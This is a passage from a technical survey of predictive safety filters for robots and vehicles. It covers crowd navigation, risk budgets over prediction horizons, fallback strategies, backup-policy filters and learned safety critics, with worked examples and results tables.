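Trautman first tested the idea on a video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of 10 runs, the planners had the same start and destination as a pedestrian who had crossed the crowd. The cooperative planner's paths averaged 370 pixels, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that predicted each person separately and usually went around the crowd. The people in the video had made room for the pedestrian, not a robot, so the test showed only that the cooperative planner could anticipate gaps that really opened.

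In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues then sent a real robot 6 metres through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. They collected 488 runs with several planners and human drivers. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the researchers counted that run as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
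|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperative, one known goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperative, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The robot with separate predictions was too cautious about the middle of the room, so it tended to creep along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. The cooperative planners also failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre, when the crowd stood almost shoulder to shoulder.

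The planner with separate predictions used only each person's most likely path and added no margin for uncertainty, so its failures support Trautman's claim that growing margins are not the only cause of freezing. The team also tested a simple planner that looked 0.5 seconds ahead, the time the robot needed to stop. It was always safe, but it made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre, so a short horizon doesn't prevent freezing either. The experiment didn't vary the horizon of any one planner, so it can't show how much freezing a longer horizon adds.

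Cooperative prediction also introduces a new error, because a safety filter that assumes people will step aside can falsely accept an action when they haven't seen the robot. In crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, people hardly noticed the robot in its original form, a low platform with a camera and a laptop, so the team gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

### Risk that adds up over the steps

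The corridor's margin covers every error within a fixed bound. For many systems, the designer can't give such a bound and instead accepts a small risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of a violation anywhere along the plan. The chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the chances at each step, so the simplest method divides the accepted risk equally among the steps. With 50 steps, each is allowed a 0.02 per cent chance of a violation.

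For normally distributed errors, the margin against a limit on one side has to rise from 2.33 standard deviations for a 1 per cent risk to 3.54 for a 0.02 per cent risk. If the errors aren't normally distributed, the designer can use conformal prediction, which sets the margin directly from recorded errors. It works like this:

1. Compare the model's predictions with n recorded runs that played no part in training it.
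2. Sort the n errors at the chosen step from smallest to largest.
3. For a risk δ, use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin.

That position must exist in the list, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1. A risk of 1 per cent requires 99 runs, and a risk of 0.02 per cent requires 4,999. With exactly 4,999 runs, the margin is the largest error, so a single unusual run can determine it.

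| Steps | Risk per step, if 1% in total | Normal margin (standard deviations) | Calibration runs needed | Chance of a false alarm, at 1% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 999 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 3.54 | 4,999 | 39.5% |
| 200 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 19,999 | 86.6% |

The last column applies to a check that raises an alarm at any step where a predicted danger score passes a threshold. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a check over 50 steps rejects almost 40 per cent of safe plans. A higher threshold rejects fewer safe plans but misses more real dangers. Suppose the scores of safe steps are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a real danger at one step raises its score by 4. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per step and misses 5 per cent of such dangers.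 A threshold of 3.54 lowers the chance of a false alarm over 50 steps to about 1 per cent but misses 32 per cent of the dangers.

Accumulating errors widen the tube much more than dividing the budget does. If independent errors add up from step to step, their standard deviation after 50 steps is about 7 times what it was after one. Dividing the budget multiplies the margin by only another 1.5.

Equal division is almost exact when the errors at different steps are independent, but compounding errors are not. A vehicle that has drifted past a wall by step 40 has probably drifted past it at step 50 too, and the sum counts this one failure many times. Suppose the drift is a sum of independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero, and there is a straight wall on one side. The chance of crossing the wall's position at any of the 50 steps is then at most twice the chance of being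 past it at the last step. A constant margin of 2.58 standard deviations of the final error is therefore enough, which is 27 per cent less than equal division requires at the last step. This margin is larger than necessary early on, but plans usually fail at the end, where the tube is widest.

Conformal prediction can use the same correlation. The designer divides each step's error by a typical size for that step, fixed in advance from other data, and records only the largest result from each 50-step run. A single margin on this number covers the whole plan at 1 per cent risk and requires only 99 runs, compared with 4,999 when each step is calibrated separately. With 4,999 runs, the margin is the 4,950th smallest of the recorded errors, so the sizes of the 49 larger ones no longer affect it. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, and they may not once the filter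 starts to change the system's behaviour.

Wabersich and Zeilinger use another method to avoid dividing the risk. Their model's uncertainty comes from unknown but fixed parameters, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. They construct a set that contains the true parameters with, for example, 95 per cent probability. If it does contain them, the resulting error bound holds at every step, so the risk stays at 5 per cent however long the horizon is. The tube can still widen with each step, but the designer doesn't have to widen it further to allow for the number of steps. This method doesn't work for gusts of wind or other disturbances that change at every step.

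### Treating near and distant steps differently

The filter replans after every action, so a tube that covers every possible error over the whole horizon protects a plan the system will probably never complete. Several methods relax the requirements on distant steps, and they differ in how much of the safety guarantee they keep.

*Once upon a time step* (Parsi, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that keeps linear systems within their constraints despite bounded disturbances and model errors. The check allows only for the errors that can occur during the current step. It tightens the constraints along the plan just enough that, whatever happens in that step, the next check will also find a plan. So once one check succeeds, all later checks do too. Every successful check starts from a state that meets the constraints, so the system never violates them, even though the later part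 of a given plan might do so in the worst case.

Finding these margins is a difficult nonconvex optimisation, but the designer does it only once, before the system runs. The online check then follows a single predicted path, as it would with an exact model. In simulations, this method controlled the system better than leading robust methods and took about a tenth of the computing time. The proof requires a linear model with known error bounds, so it doesn't extend directly to a neural network that simulates a walking robot.

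In *Probabilistic model predictive control for extended prediction horizons*, Brüdigam, Teutsch and colleagues (2021) use a detailed model for the near steps and require the plan to meet the constraints under every disturbance within the bounds. For the distant steps, they use a simpler model with longer time steps and require the plan to meet the constraints only with a certain probability. They demonstrate the method on a simulated mobile robot. If the vehicle in the corridor planned the first second in steps of 0.1 seconds and the next 3 seconds in steps of 0.5, it would need 16 steps instead of 40.

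Such a plan is protected against the worst case only in its near part. The distant part can fail with the permitted probability, or more often if the simple model is wrong, and the coarse steps can miss a brief violation. Because the distant constraints are weaker, passing one check doesn't guarantee that any plan will pass the next. To guarantee that, the designer needs an additional safeguard, such as requiring the near part to always end in a terminal safe set.

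A probabilistic constraint extends the horizon more when errors cancel out over the plan. Suppose the corridor vehicle has a fixed steering plan and its acceleration error takes a new random value between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s² every 0.1 seconds. These errors largely cancel, and if the check allows a 1 per cent collision risk for each wall at the last step, the limit rises from 2 seconds to about 4. If the error comes from a misaligned wheel, it has one unknown value for the whole plan, so nothing cancels. With the same range and accepted risk, the limit rises only to 2.02 seconds.

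## What runs when the check finds no safe plan

A check can fail to find a safe plan because the safety margins rule out every plan, because the search misses one that exists, or because it runs out of time. The motors still need a command, so the system's safety then depends on the fallback.

### A horizon that shrinks one step at a time

In the predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger, the fallback starts with the same optimisation over a shorter horizon. At every time step, the filter does the following:

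1. It looks for a plan of the full length N. If it finds one, it applies the first action and resets a counter j to 0.
2. If it finds none, it adds 1 to j and looks for a plan of length N − j that ends in the terminal safe set. It applies the first action of that plan.
3. Once j reaches N, it hands over to the terminal controller, the known controller that keeps the system safe from anywhere in the terminal safe set.

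With N = 20, the filter can solve problems of 19 steps, then 18, and so on down to 1 before the terminal controller takes over. It tries the full horizon first at every time step, so it stops shortening the horizon as soon as it finds a full-length plan again.

With an exact model, the shorter problem always has a solution. The last full plan had 20 actions and ended in the terminal safe set. After the first action, the system is exactly where the model predicted, so the other 19 actions still lead to that set. The filter could replay them, but solving the problem again lets it pick an action closer to the one the learning algorithm proposes, so the algorithm keeps some influence during the countdown.

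The full problem can fail even when the model is exact. The nested sets described earlier relied on a controller that holds the system inside the terminal set. The 2018 filter only requires its terminal controller to keep the system within the constraints forever, so the system may leave the terminal set. In the pendulum experiment, the set contained angles up to 30 degrees and speeds up to 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller applied no torque. A frictionless pendulum 1 metre long, released at 30 degrees, never swings beyond that angle, but it passes the bottom at about 93 degrees per second, which is outside the set. A plan that ends in the set after 20 steps may therefore have no extension that ends there after 21. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger instead assume a controller that holds the system in the set. With an exact model, one successful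 check then guarantees that all later ones succeed.

The countdown also works when the model is slightly wrong. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for any amount of constraint tightening, if the model error is small enough and the first check finds a plan, the system stays safe with the probability the designer chose. The tightening leaves room for a corrected version of the old plan, so the shorter problem still has a solution.

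### When the prediction has already failed

The proof doesn't cover larger errors. A strong gust or a wrong friction value can take the system to a state from which even the shortened problem has no solution, and the 2018 algorithm has no step for that case. Wabersich and Zeilinger later wrote that such situations are common in practice and have severe consequences, because the filter can't produce a sensible action when the system most needs one.

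A simpler filter might replay the stored actions without solving anything. Suppose the cart from the earlier example is 14 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. Its stored plan brakes at 4 m/s², which should stop it after 12.5 metres, but the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 80 per cent of the commanded deceleration. If the filter replays the plan, the cart needs 15.6 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 3 m/s. If the filter measures the cart's speed after half a second and switches to full braking, the cart stops 0.6 metres short of the wall. If it waits a full second to do this, the cart still hits the wall.

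*A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) warns against replaying stored actions because they don't account for changes in the robot's state or surroundings. It recommends stopping the robot and using the log to find out why the problem was infeasible. A longer horizon makes replaying more dangerous because the stored plan lasts longer. With steps of 0.02 seconds, 50 stored actions cover one second and 200 cover four, and the last actions depend on the least reliable predictions.

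### Recovery with soft constraints

When no plan meets the constraints, a filter can search for the plan that violates them least. Engineers call this softening the constraints. The limits on actions stay hard, since a motor can't exceed its maximum torque, but a plan may exceed the limits on states at a penalty.

Simple softening always produces an action, but it may never bring the system back to safety. Suppose the best plan breaks a limit by 0.3 metres at step 3. One time step later, the same plan breaks it by 0.3 metres at step 2, so the total violation is unchanged. The optimiser could then switch to an equally good plan that postpones the violation to step 3 again, and repeat this forever.

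Wabersich and Zeilinger prevent this with a predictive control barrier function. Let c(x) ≤ 0 describe the allowed states, and let ξ(i) be the amount by which the plan exceeds the limits at step i. Before the usual filter problem, the system solves

```
minimise     α · ξ(N) + Σ ‖ξ(i)‖           for i = 0, …, N−1

subject to   c(x(i)) ≤ −Δ(i) + ξ(i),       ξ(i) ≥ 0
             h(x(N)) ≤ ξ(N),               ξ(N) ≥ 0
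```

together with the model and the action limits. Δ(i) is a small margin that grows with each step. In the example, if it grows by 0.01 metres per step, the violation counts as 0.33 at step 3 but only 0.32 at step 2, so postponing it now costs more than getting it over with. The function h is a control barrier function that is zero or negative on the terminal safe set. It ensures progress when no plan can reach that set within N steps, provided the weight α is large enough. The filter then solves its usual problem with the limits relaxed by exactly the amounts ξ(i).

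The method guarantees that a system starting in the recovery region, which is larger than the safe set, converges back to the safe set if no further disturbances occur. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated car that had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line, with a horizon of 50 steps (2.5 seconds). They started the car at the extreme points of the recovery region, and it returned every time.

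In exchange, the designer gives up the guarantee that the system never breaks a limit. The theorem doesn't bound how long recovery takes, and the system may break limits until it recovers. This trade-off is reasonable for a car that has drifted over a lane marking. The method helps much less if the limit is a wall, because the plan with the smallest violation may still be a crash. The growing margins also make the safe set slightly smaller than the ordinary filter's.

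Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, extend the guarantee to continuing disturbances. The system then settles near the safe set, at a distance that depends on the size of the disturbances. The method's main practical drawback is that it solves two optimisation problems at every step. To address this, they train a neural network to estimate the smallest achievable violation, so the filter only has to predict one step ahead, however long the original horizon was.

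In a simulation of a miniature race car among nine obstacles, the original method took 500 milliseconds per step on average. The network took 0.26 milliseconds to approve a safe action, and the filter took 37 milliseconds to replace an unsafe one. The car's control step lasted 20 milliseconds, so even the faster filter would be too slow when it had to replace an action. Computing the training data took 20 hours on 48 processor cores.

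Errors in the network can cause unnecessary corrections. In a pendulum test, Didier and Zeilinger deliberately used a network too small to fit the data. Inside the safe set, its corrections totaled 9.3 times those of the original method. Training the network to give negative values inside the safe set, which leaves room for error around zero, reduced the factor to 3.5.

### No plan exists, or the search found none

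When a search returns nothing, the filter often can't tell whether the problem is truly infeasible.

Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right. Many optimisers start with one plan and improve it through small changes. If the starting plan goes left and the left side is blocked, small changes won't move the plan to the open right side, because the plans in between would hit the pillar. The optimiser then fails to find a safe plan even though one exists. A longer horizon can bring more such obstacles into the problem.

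The best fallback depends on why the check found no safe plan. If the search missed a safe plan, the model may still be accurate, and the rest of the old plan is a good fallback. If the old plan breaks a constraint when the filter simulates it from the newly measured state, the earlier prediction was wrong, and following the rest of the plan is risky. This simulation involves no search, so the filter can usually run it at every step.

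Even when the solver reports success, its plan needs checking. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends that a controller verify four things before using a solution: the actions are within the motors' limits, the plan meets the constraints, the planned states follow from the model, and the answer has arrived in time.

Proving that no plan exists can take much longer than finding one. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) reports that a robust planner that optimises its path and feedback rule together took 5.2 seconds on average and up to 42 seconds, because states from which no plan existed were very hard for it to detect. A version that only tested for feasibility took at most 6.8 seconds, and the paper's learned filter took at most 0.26 seconds.

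*ElastiQP* (2026) describes the same problem in fast robot controllers. A widely used type of solver could take more than 93 milliseconds to report that a single time step had no solution, when the controller had only 1 millisecond. The check can therefore be slowest when the system needs its fallback. The paper proposes an alternative that always returns an answer by relaxing the constraints, though the answer may break some of them.

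### Computing time as a second cause of fallbacks

Planning over a longer horizon also takes more computing time. If the solver then misses its deadline, the fallback runs even though a safe plan may exist. A longer horizon can therefore increase fallback use even with an exact model.

How fast computation time grows with the horizon depends on the method. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes an early-warning check for attacks on industrial plants, and the check's worst-case time grew only in proportion to the horizon. A forecast of 1,000 steps, or half an hour, took about 1.3 seconds, within the 1.8-second sampling period. The method in *Backup Plan Constrained Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (2023) simulates randomly drawn action sequences, and its computation time grew with the square of the horizon. It could run every 0.1 seconds with 1,000 samples and 50 steps,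 so 100 steps would take about 0.4 seconds.

In *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control*, Mümken, Schwung and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of drones that had to swap places without colliding. The computation per step again grew more than proportionally with the horizon. A short fixed horizon failed to keep the drones apart, while a long one took a lot of computation and didn't complete every swap. The team's method, which lengthens the horizon only when a drone predicts a conflict, kept the drones apart in every run.

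In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) compared horizons of 10 steps (1 second) and 20 steps (2 seconds) for a simulated car that had to park. Four learned policies, one for each parking space, proposed paths. Their filter solved a single problem that favoured safe paths close to any of the probable proposals. They compared it with a filter that followed only the most probable path and one that solved a separate problem for each path and picked the best result. In 50 of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side that the policies initially preferred. The table shows how often the car reached a space within 50 seconds.

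| Filter | Wall, N = 10 | Wall, N = 20 | No wall, N = 10 | No wall, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable path only | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Four separate problems | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| One problem for all paths | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

No filtered car collided with anything, so every failure was a car that stayed safe but didn't park in time. In all 50 scenarios without the wall, the longer horizon stopped the simplest filter from stalling. With the wall, doubling the horizon didn't help that filter at all, because it kept following a path it couldn't complete. Considering other paths solved that problem even at the shorter horizon. However, Jun and Joa's filter has no terminal safe set, and they don't guarantee that one successful check will be followed by another.

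They published solve times only for N = 20. The table below compares these with the times Didier and Zeilinger measured for Wabersich and Zeilinger's soft-constrained filter.

| Check | Horizon | Average time per step | Time between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-constrained filter, pendulum | 10 steps (1 s) | 21 ms | 100 ms |
| Jun and Joa, one problem for all paths | 20 steps (2 s) | 80–81 ms | 100 ms |
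| Jun and Joa, four separate problems | 20 steps (2 s) | 237–351 ms | 100 ms |
| Soft-constrained filter, race car | 50 steps (1 s) | 500 ms | 20 ms |

The systems, solvers and computers differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. The horizon is one second for both the pendulum and the race car, but the car has more state variables and needs five times as many steps because its steps are shorter. In the last two rows, the solver takes longer than the time available. A simulation can pause until the solver finishes, but a real car would have to run its fallback at most steps.

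A controller can also be fast on average and still miss some deadlines. *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* (2026) reports tests of a controller that had 16.67 milliseconds to compute each command. The researchers ended a trial after two missed deadlines in a row, and some trials ended this way even though at least 99 per cent of the commands were ready in time. If misses were independent and affected 1 step in 100, two in a row would occur only about once every three minutes. But real delays tend to cluster, because a problem that is hard at one step is usually still hard at the next.

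A solver may also run much more slowly on the robot than alone in the laboratory. *DTAA* (Nordström, Lindquist and Nikolakopoulos, 2024) describes a four-legged robot that detects people and plans 4 seconds ahead to avoid them. Detecting people in an image took about 30 milliseconds in isolation, but delays were roughly ten times as long when the rest of the robot's software ran on the same computer.

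Even an answer that arrives in time is slightly out of date, because the cart keeps moving during the calculation. At 10 m/s, it travels 0.8 metres in 80 milliseconds and 5 metres in 500. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises planning from the state the system is predicted to be in when the answer takes effect. This adds another prediction, which becomes less reliable as the computation gets longer. *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (2024) found in tests that collisions fell rapidly as the prediction horizon grew, but that the extra computation could reduce the vehicle's overall performance.

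### Three filters built around a backup policy

Some filters avoid searching for a plan by relying on a backup policy that the designer prepares in advance. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three of them. All three simulate the backup policy and require it to reach a terminal safe set without breaking a constraint, but they use the simulation differently:

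- A backup control barrier function works like the Segway filter described earlier, with the backup policy as the simulated policy. It corrects the proposed action and doesn't normally carry out the backup policy itself.
- Model predictive shielding is Bastani's method from the opening section, which tests one step of the original controller followed by the backup policy.
- Gatekeeper simulates the original controller for various lengths of time before the switch to the backup policy. It looks for the longest time that works and leaves the original controller in charge if that time is greater than zero.

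Let T_H be the longest time that gatekeeper considers for the original controller. It computes

```
T_S = the largest t between 0 and T_H such that
      t seconds of the original controller, followed by the backup policy,
      break no constraint and end in the terminal safe set
```

Shielding tests only one value of t, a single control step. Gatekeeper includes this value in its search, so whenever shielding lets the original controller run, gatekeeper does too. Kim and colleagues prove nearly the same result for the backup control barrier function, with a possible exception at the edge of the set of states where that filter doesn't intervene.

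They tested the filters in a simulated hallway. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to reach a goal at the far end while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s. A pocket in the side wall was the only refuge along the way. The original controller drove the robot straight toward the goal. The backup policy drove it to the pocket and kept it there, or kept it at the goal if it had already arrived. The results are averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

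| Filter | Steps with original controller in charge | Average approved time before a switch | Reached the goal | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | – | no | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 0.06 s | no | 1.3 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | 6.0 s | yes | 10.9 ms |

The first two filters sent the robot back towards the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. From partway down the hallway, the robot could no longer retreat to the pocket in time, so these filters didn't let it go that far. But from there it could still have reached the goal before the obstacle caught up. Gatekeeper found this option because it also simulated switching to the backup policy several seconds later, when the robot would already be at the goal. With Gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once, then left the pocket and completed the task.

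Gatekeeper's advantage in this case came from simulating up to 10 more seconds of the robot's intended path, which reduced reliance on the backup policy. All three filters simulated the backup policy itself for 12 seconds, so a longer backup simulation doesn't explain the difference. Testing the switching times in parallel cut the average computation time from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds, the same as shielding's.

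A second test put a car in a clear lane of a five-lane road, with another vehicle in the next lane. The backup policy was to move to an empty lane beyond that vehicle. Gatekeeper left the original controller in charge for the whole drive, while shielding did so 67.5 per cent of the time and the backup control barrier function 60.8 per cent. The other two filters began unnecessary lane changes because their safety checks depended mainly on whether the car could change lanes right away.

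Five simulated trials per task are a small sample, but the proofs support the direction of the result. The size of the effect depends on the backup policy, the model and T_H. Kim and colleagues note that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding if T_H is too short or if it tests too few switching times. A poor backup policy makes all three filters more cautious.

Gatekeeper's longer simulation also depends more on the obstacle forecast. If the predicted speed is 5 per cent too low, the predicted position is off by 1.5 metres after 10 seconds. Gatekeeper needs only one successful switching time, so it has the same weakness as any search for a single safe-looking plan. With a step of 0.05 seconds and a T_H of 10 seconds, it can test 200 switching times, although their errors are correlated because the simulations share much of their path.

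### When the fallback is dangerous

Stopping is a common fallback, but it is safe only where nothing will run into the system. In the hallway, a robot that stopped in the obstacle's path would be hit, so the backup policy had to reach the pocket. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

On a motorway, a stop meant to prevent a collision can cause one. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 5 m/s² because its check has found no safe plan. If the rear car brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, it hits the front car at a relative speed of 7.5 m/s. A terminal safe set that counts every stationary car as safe ignores the traffic behind that car, so the check would approve this stop at any horizon.

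Pulling out of traffic can also be the wrong fallback. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull out of traffic, and the car dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise described the error in the recall report it filed with the US road-safety regulator the following month. It recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a crash. Pulling over is usually safer than standing in a traffic lane, but here it was far more dangerous because the software had misjudged the situation. Although a collision triggered this manoeuvre rather than a failed lookahead check, any fallback can fail in the same way.

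## Horizon tests on learned safety predictors in robots and games

Ju and colleagues varied the horizon of a learned safety check, or safety critic, for a simulated four-legged robot and recorded how often the robot completed its run. They trained the critic with horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. The simulation runs at 50 steps per second, so the longest horizon is one second. The experiments on world-model planners described earlier measured reward rather than completed runs.

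### Four horizons on one robot

An unsafe label means the robot failed within the next H steps. If the failure was k steps away, the label has a weight of 0.95^k, which is 0.60 at 10 steps, 0.28 at 25 and 0.08 at 50. Failures become rare as the policy improves, so the researchers stored safe and unsafe states separately and drew 80 per cent of each training batch from the unsafe ones.

The filter uses five critics trained from different random starting points. It takes a pessimistic average of their scores, in effect the mean of the two lowest. When the robot enters unfamiliar conditions, the scores tend to spread out and this average drops.

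The main version of the critic takes the state and the proposed action as input, so it needs no simulation at run time. Let u₀ be the proposed action, a the rate at which changes to the action raise the score, and c the value that a·u must reach to keep the score from dropping too fast. The filter applies

```
u = u₀ + a · max(0, c − a·u₀) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)
```

where σ is the standard deviation of the five scores and λ is 1,000. If u₀ already meets the requirement, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter moves the action in the direction that raises the score fastest. A large σ makes the correction smaller, which relaxes the requirement when the critics disagree.

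Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground with randomly varied physics, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with two kinds of disturbance. One was random noise in the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of half the action range. The other was sudden changes to the motion of its body and joints, twice as large as in training. They gradually made each disturbance more frequent and averaged the results over five training runs per horizon.

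The filter made the robot more robust at all four horizons. With a horizon of 1 step, the success rate dropped under stronger disturbances. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best or nearly the best success rate in most conditions. With 50 steps, the robot earned lower returns and in some conditions also succeeded less often, particularly under frequent pushes on uneven ground. Ju and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of values, so the ranking of the horizons is more reliable than an estimate of how much the extra 25 steps reduced performance.

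The researchers give three reasons for the decline at 50 steps: noisier labels, overfitting to the training conditions and excessive caution. All three are plausible, but the experiment compares only success and return across the horizons. The researchers would have had to compare the critics' prediction errors in training and in the tests to confirm noisier labels or overfitting, and count how often each filter changed a safe action to confirm excessive caution. A lower return could result from excessive caution or from a policy that learned less well.

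Each horizon in the experiment produced a different policy as well as a different critic, because the policy trains together with the filter and an extra training term pulls the policy's proposals towards the filter's corrections. A cleaner test of the horizon's effect would attach all four critics to the same finished policy.

The balance of safe and unsafe labels in the training data also changes with the horizon. If the sampling and weights stayed the same and each failure had at least H recorded states before it, unsafe labels outweighed safe ones by 3.8 to 1 at a horizon of 1 step, 2.2 to 1 at 25 steps and 1.4 to 1 at 50 steps. This change alone should make a long-horizon critic less cautious, so if the 50-step critic really was too cautious, something else had a stronger effect.

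Ju and colleagues came closer to measuring the two kinds of mistake in a separate test, which compared their critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor that another team built for humanoid robots. SafeFall labels only the last 100 milliseconds before a fall as unsafe, which is five steps here. They applied pushes to the robot and calculated the error rates from the last five steps of each run.

| | Critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | Critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
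|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs predicted safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe runs predicted unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Warning before failure | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The critic missed fewer failures and raised more false alarms, the trade-off expected from longer-range labels. But the two predictors also differ in training objective and number of networks. The paper's list of settings gives the critic a horizon of 5 steps, although the text recommends 25. If the critic in this comparison used 5, the horizon can't explain the difference. The error rates also don't fit the reported overall accuracy of only 55 to 62 per cent for both predictors, so the table is better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size.

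### Why a critic gets worse without simulating anything

A critic's task gets harder as the horizon grows because more distant events depend less on the present state and action and more on later actions and disturbances.

Suppose a robot walking steadily has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of being knocked over by a push. A stumbling robot faces the same risk from pushes and also has a 50 per cent chance of falling by itself within the next 10 steps. The table shows how likely each robot is to stay upright.

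| Horizon | Steady robot | Stumbling robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 95% | 48% |
| 25 steps | 88% | 44% |
| 50 steps | 78% | 39% |
| 200 steps | 37% | 18% |

If the filter intervenes whenever this chance is below 80 per cent, then with a horizon of 10 or 25 steps it corrects only the stumbling robot. At 50 steps it also corrects the steady one, although that robot's present action is fine. Every estimate in the table is exact, so the horizon causes the unnecessary correction, not an error in the critic.

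The designer can lower the threshold, but a longer horizon also makes the two robots harder to tell apart. The difference between them shrinks from 48 percentage points at 10 steps to 18 at 200. To tell them apart equally well from their labels, the critic needs about twice as many recorded runs at 50 steps as at 10, and about nine times as many at 200.

A longer horizon may also lead the filter to make its biggest changes where they help least. In the correction formula, when σ²/λ is negligible, the size of the correction is the shortfall, c − a·u₀, divided by ‖a‖. If a longer horizon halves ‖a‖, the influence of the present action on the score, the same shortfall leads to a correction twice as large.

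A longer horizon also labels more states as unsafe without adding more failures to the data. At a horizon of 50 steps, one fall marks up to 50 states as unsafe, but neighbouring states are nearly identical and share the same cause. The critic can therefore learn the details of a few falls instead of what falls have in common.

Labels also go out of date faster at longer horizons, because the policy changes during training. Suppose an early policy has a 2 per cent chance of falling at each step and the finished policy has a 0.2 per cent chance. At a horizon of 10 steps, the risk estimated from the early runs is 18 per cent, while the finished policy's risk is 2 per cent. At 50 steps, the estimate is 64 per cent and the finished policy's risk is 10 per cent. Ju and colleagues keep old unsafe states so that the critic doesn't forget rare failures, but this also keeps outdated labels in the data.

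As an alternative, they tested a critic that scores only states. This avoids some of these labels' dependence on particular actions, but the filter again needs a model, to simulate one step and find out where an action leads. In one run on uneven ground, the simulator predicted that the score would fall to about 0.5 when it actually stayed close to 1, and the filter made unnecessary corrections. Even a single simulated step can therefore cause false rejections if the model is wrong. The version without a simulator coped better with pushes, while the one with a simulator coped better with frequent action noise.

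### Short rollouts with a critic at the end

A check can also simulate the near future and leave the rest to a critic. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, built such a check for Atari games. They developed the theory in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The check uses a learned world model of the game and works like this:

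1. Simulate the proposed action, then let the learned policy continue, for a rollout of 15 steps. Repeat this 512 times.
2. Add up the predicted costs in each rollout, with a violation costing 10. Add a safety critic's estimate of the cost after the last step.
3. Count a rollout as safe if its total is below the discounted cost of a single violation at the end of a 30-step horizon.
4. If at least 99 per cent of the rollouts are safe, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, hand control to a backup policy trained only to minimise cost.

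In Atari games, 30 steps last two seconds. The designer accepts a 10 per cent chance of a violation in that time. The check subtracts an allowance ε of 9 percentage points for estimation error, which leaves 1 per cent and gives the 99 per cent figure.

The allowance makes the check very cautious, because no more than 5 of the 512 rollouts may contain a violation. Even with an exact model, the check would block an action with a 1 per cent risk about 40 per cent of the time, and an action with a 2 per cent risk about 94 per cent of the time. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this rule can be too conservative. Adding the allowance instead of subtracting it would lower the required share of safe rollouts to 81 per cent, but the check could then pass actions that exceed the accepted risk.

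If the model is accurate enough, the estimated risk is within ε of the real one with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the number of rollouts m satisfies

```
m ≥ (2 / ε²) · ln(2 / δ)
```

For ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires 1,309 rollouts. Goodall and Belardinelli used 512 and relied on a bound that covers only overestimates of safety. The formula doesn't include the horizon, so a longer horizon doesn't require more rollouts.

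A longer horizon requires a better model. The 2023 theorem allows a total variation distance of ε/n between the predicted and real next states, where n is the horizon. This bound seems too lenient. Suppose the real system has a chance of ε/n of a violation at each step and the model predicts none. Over n steps, the model then underestimates the risk by almost ε, which leaves hardly any room for sampling error.

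*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a stricter condition, which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, to ε²/(2n²). This keeps the total variation distance below ε/(2n), so model error accounts for at most half of ε. With n = 30, the distance must be below 0.0015 in every state. If the model predicts a normal distribution with the right spread, its mean can be off by only 0.3 per cent of a standard deviation.

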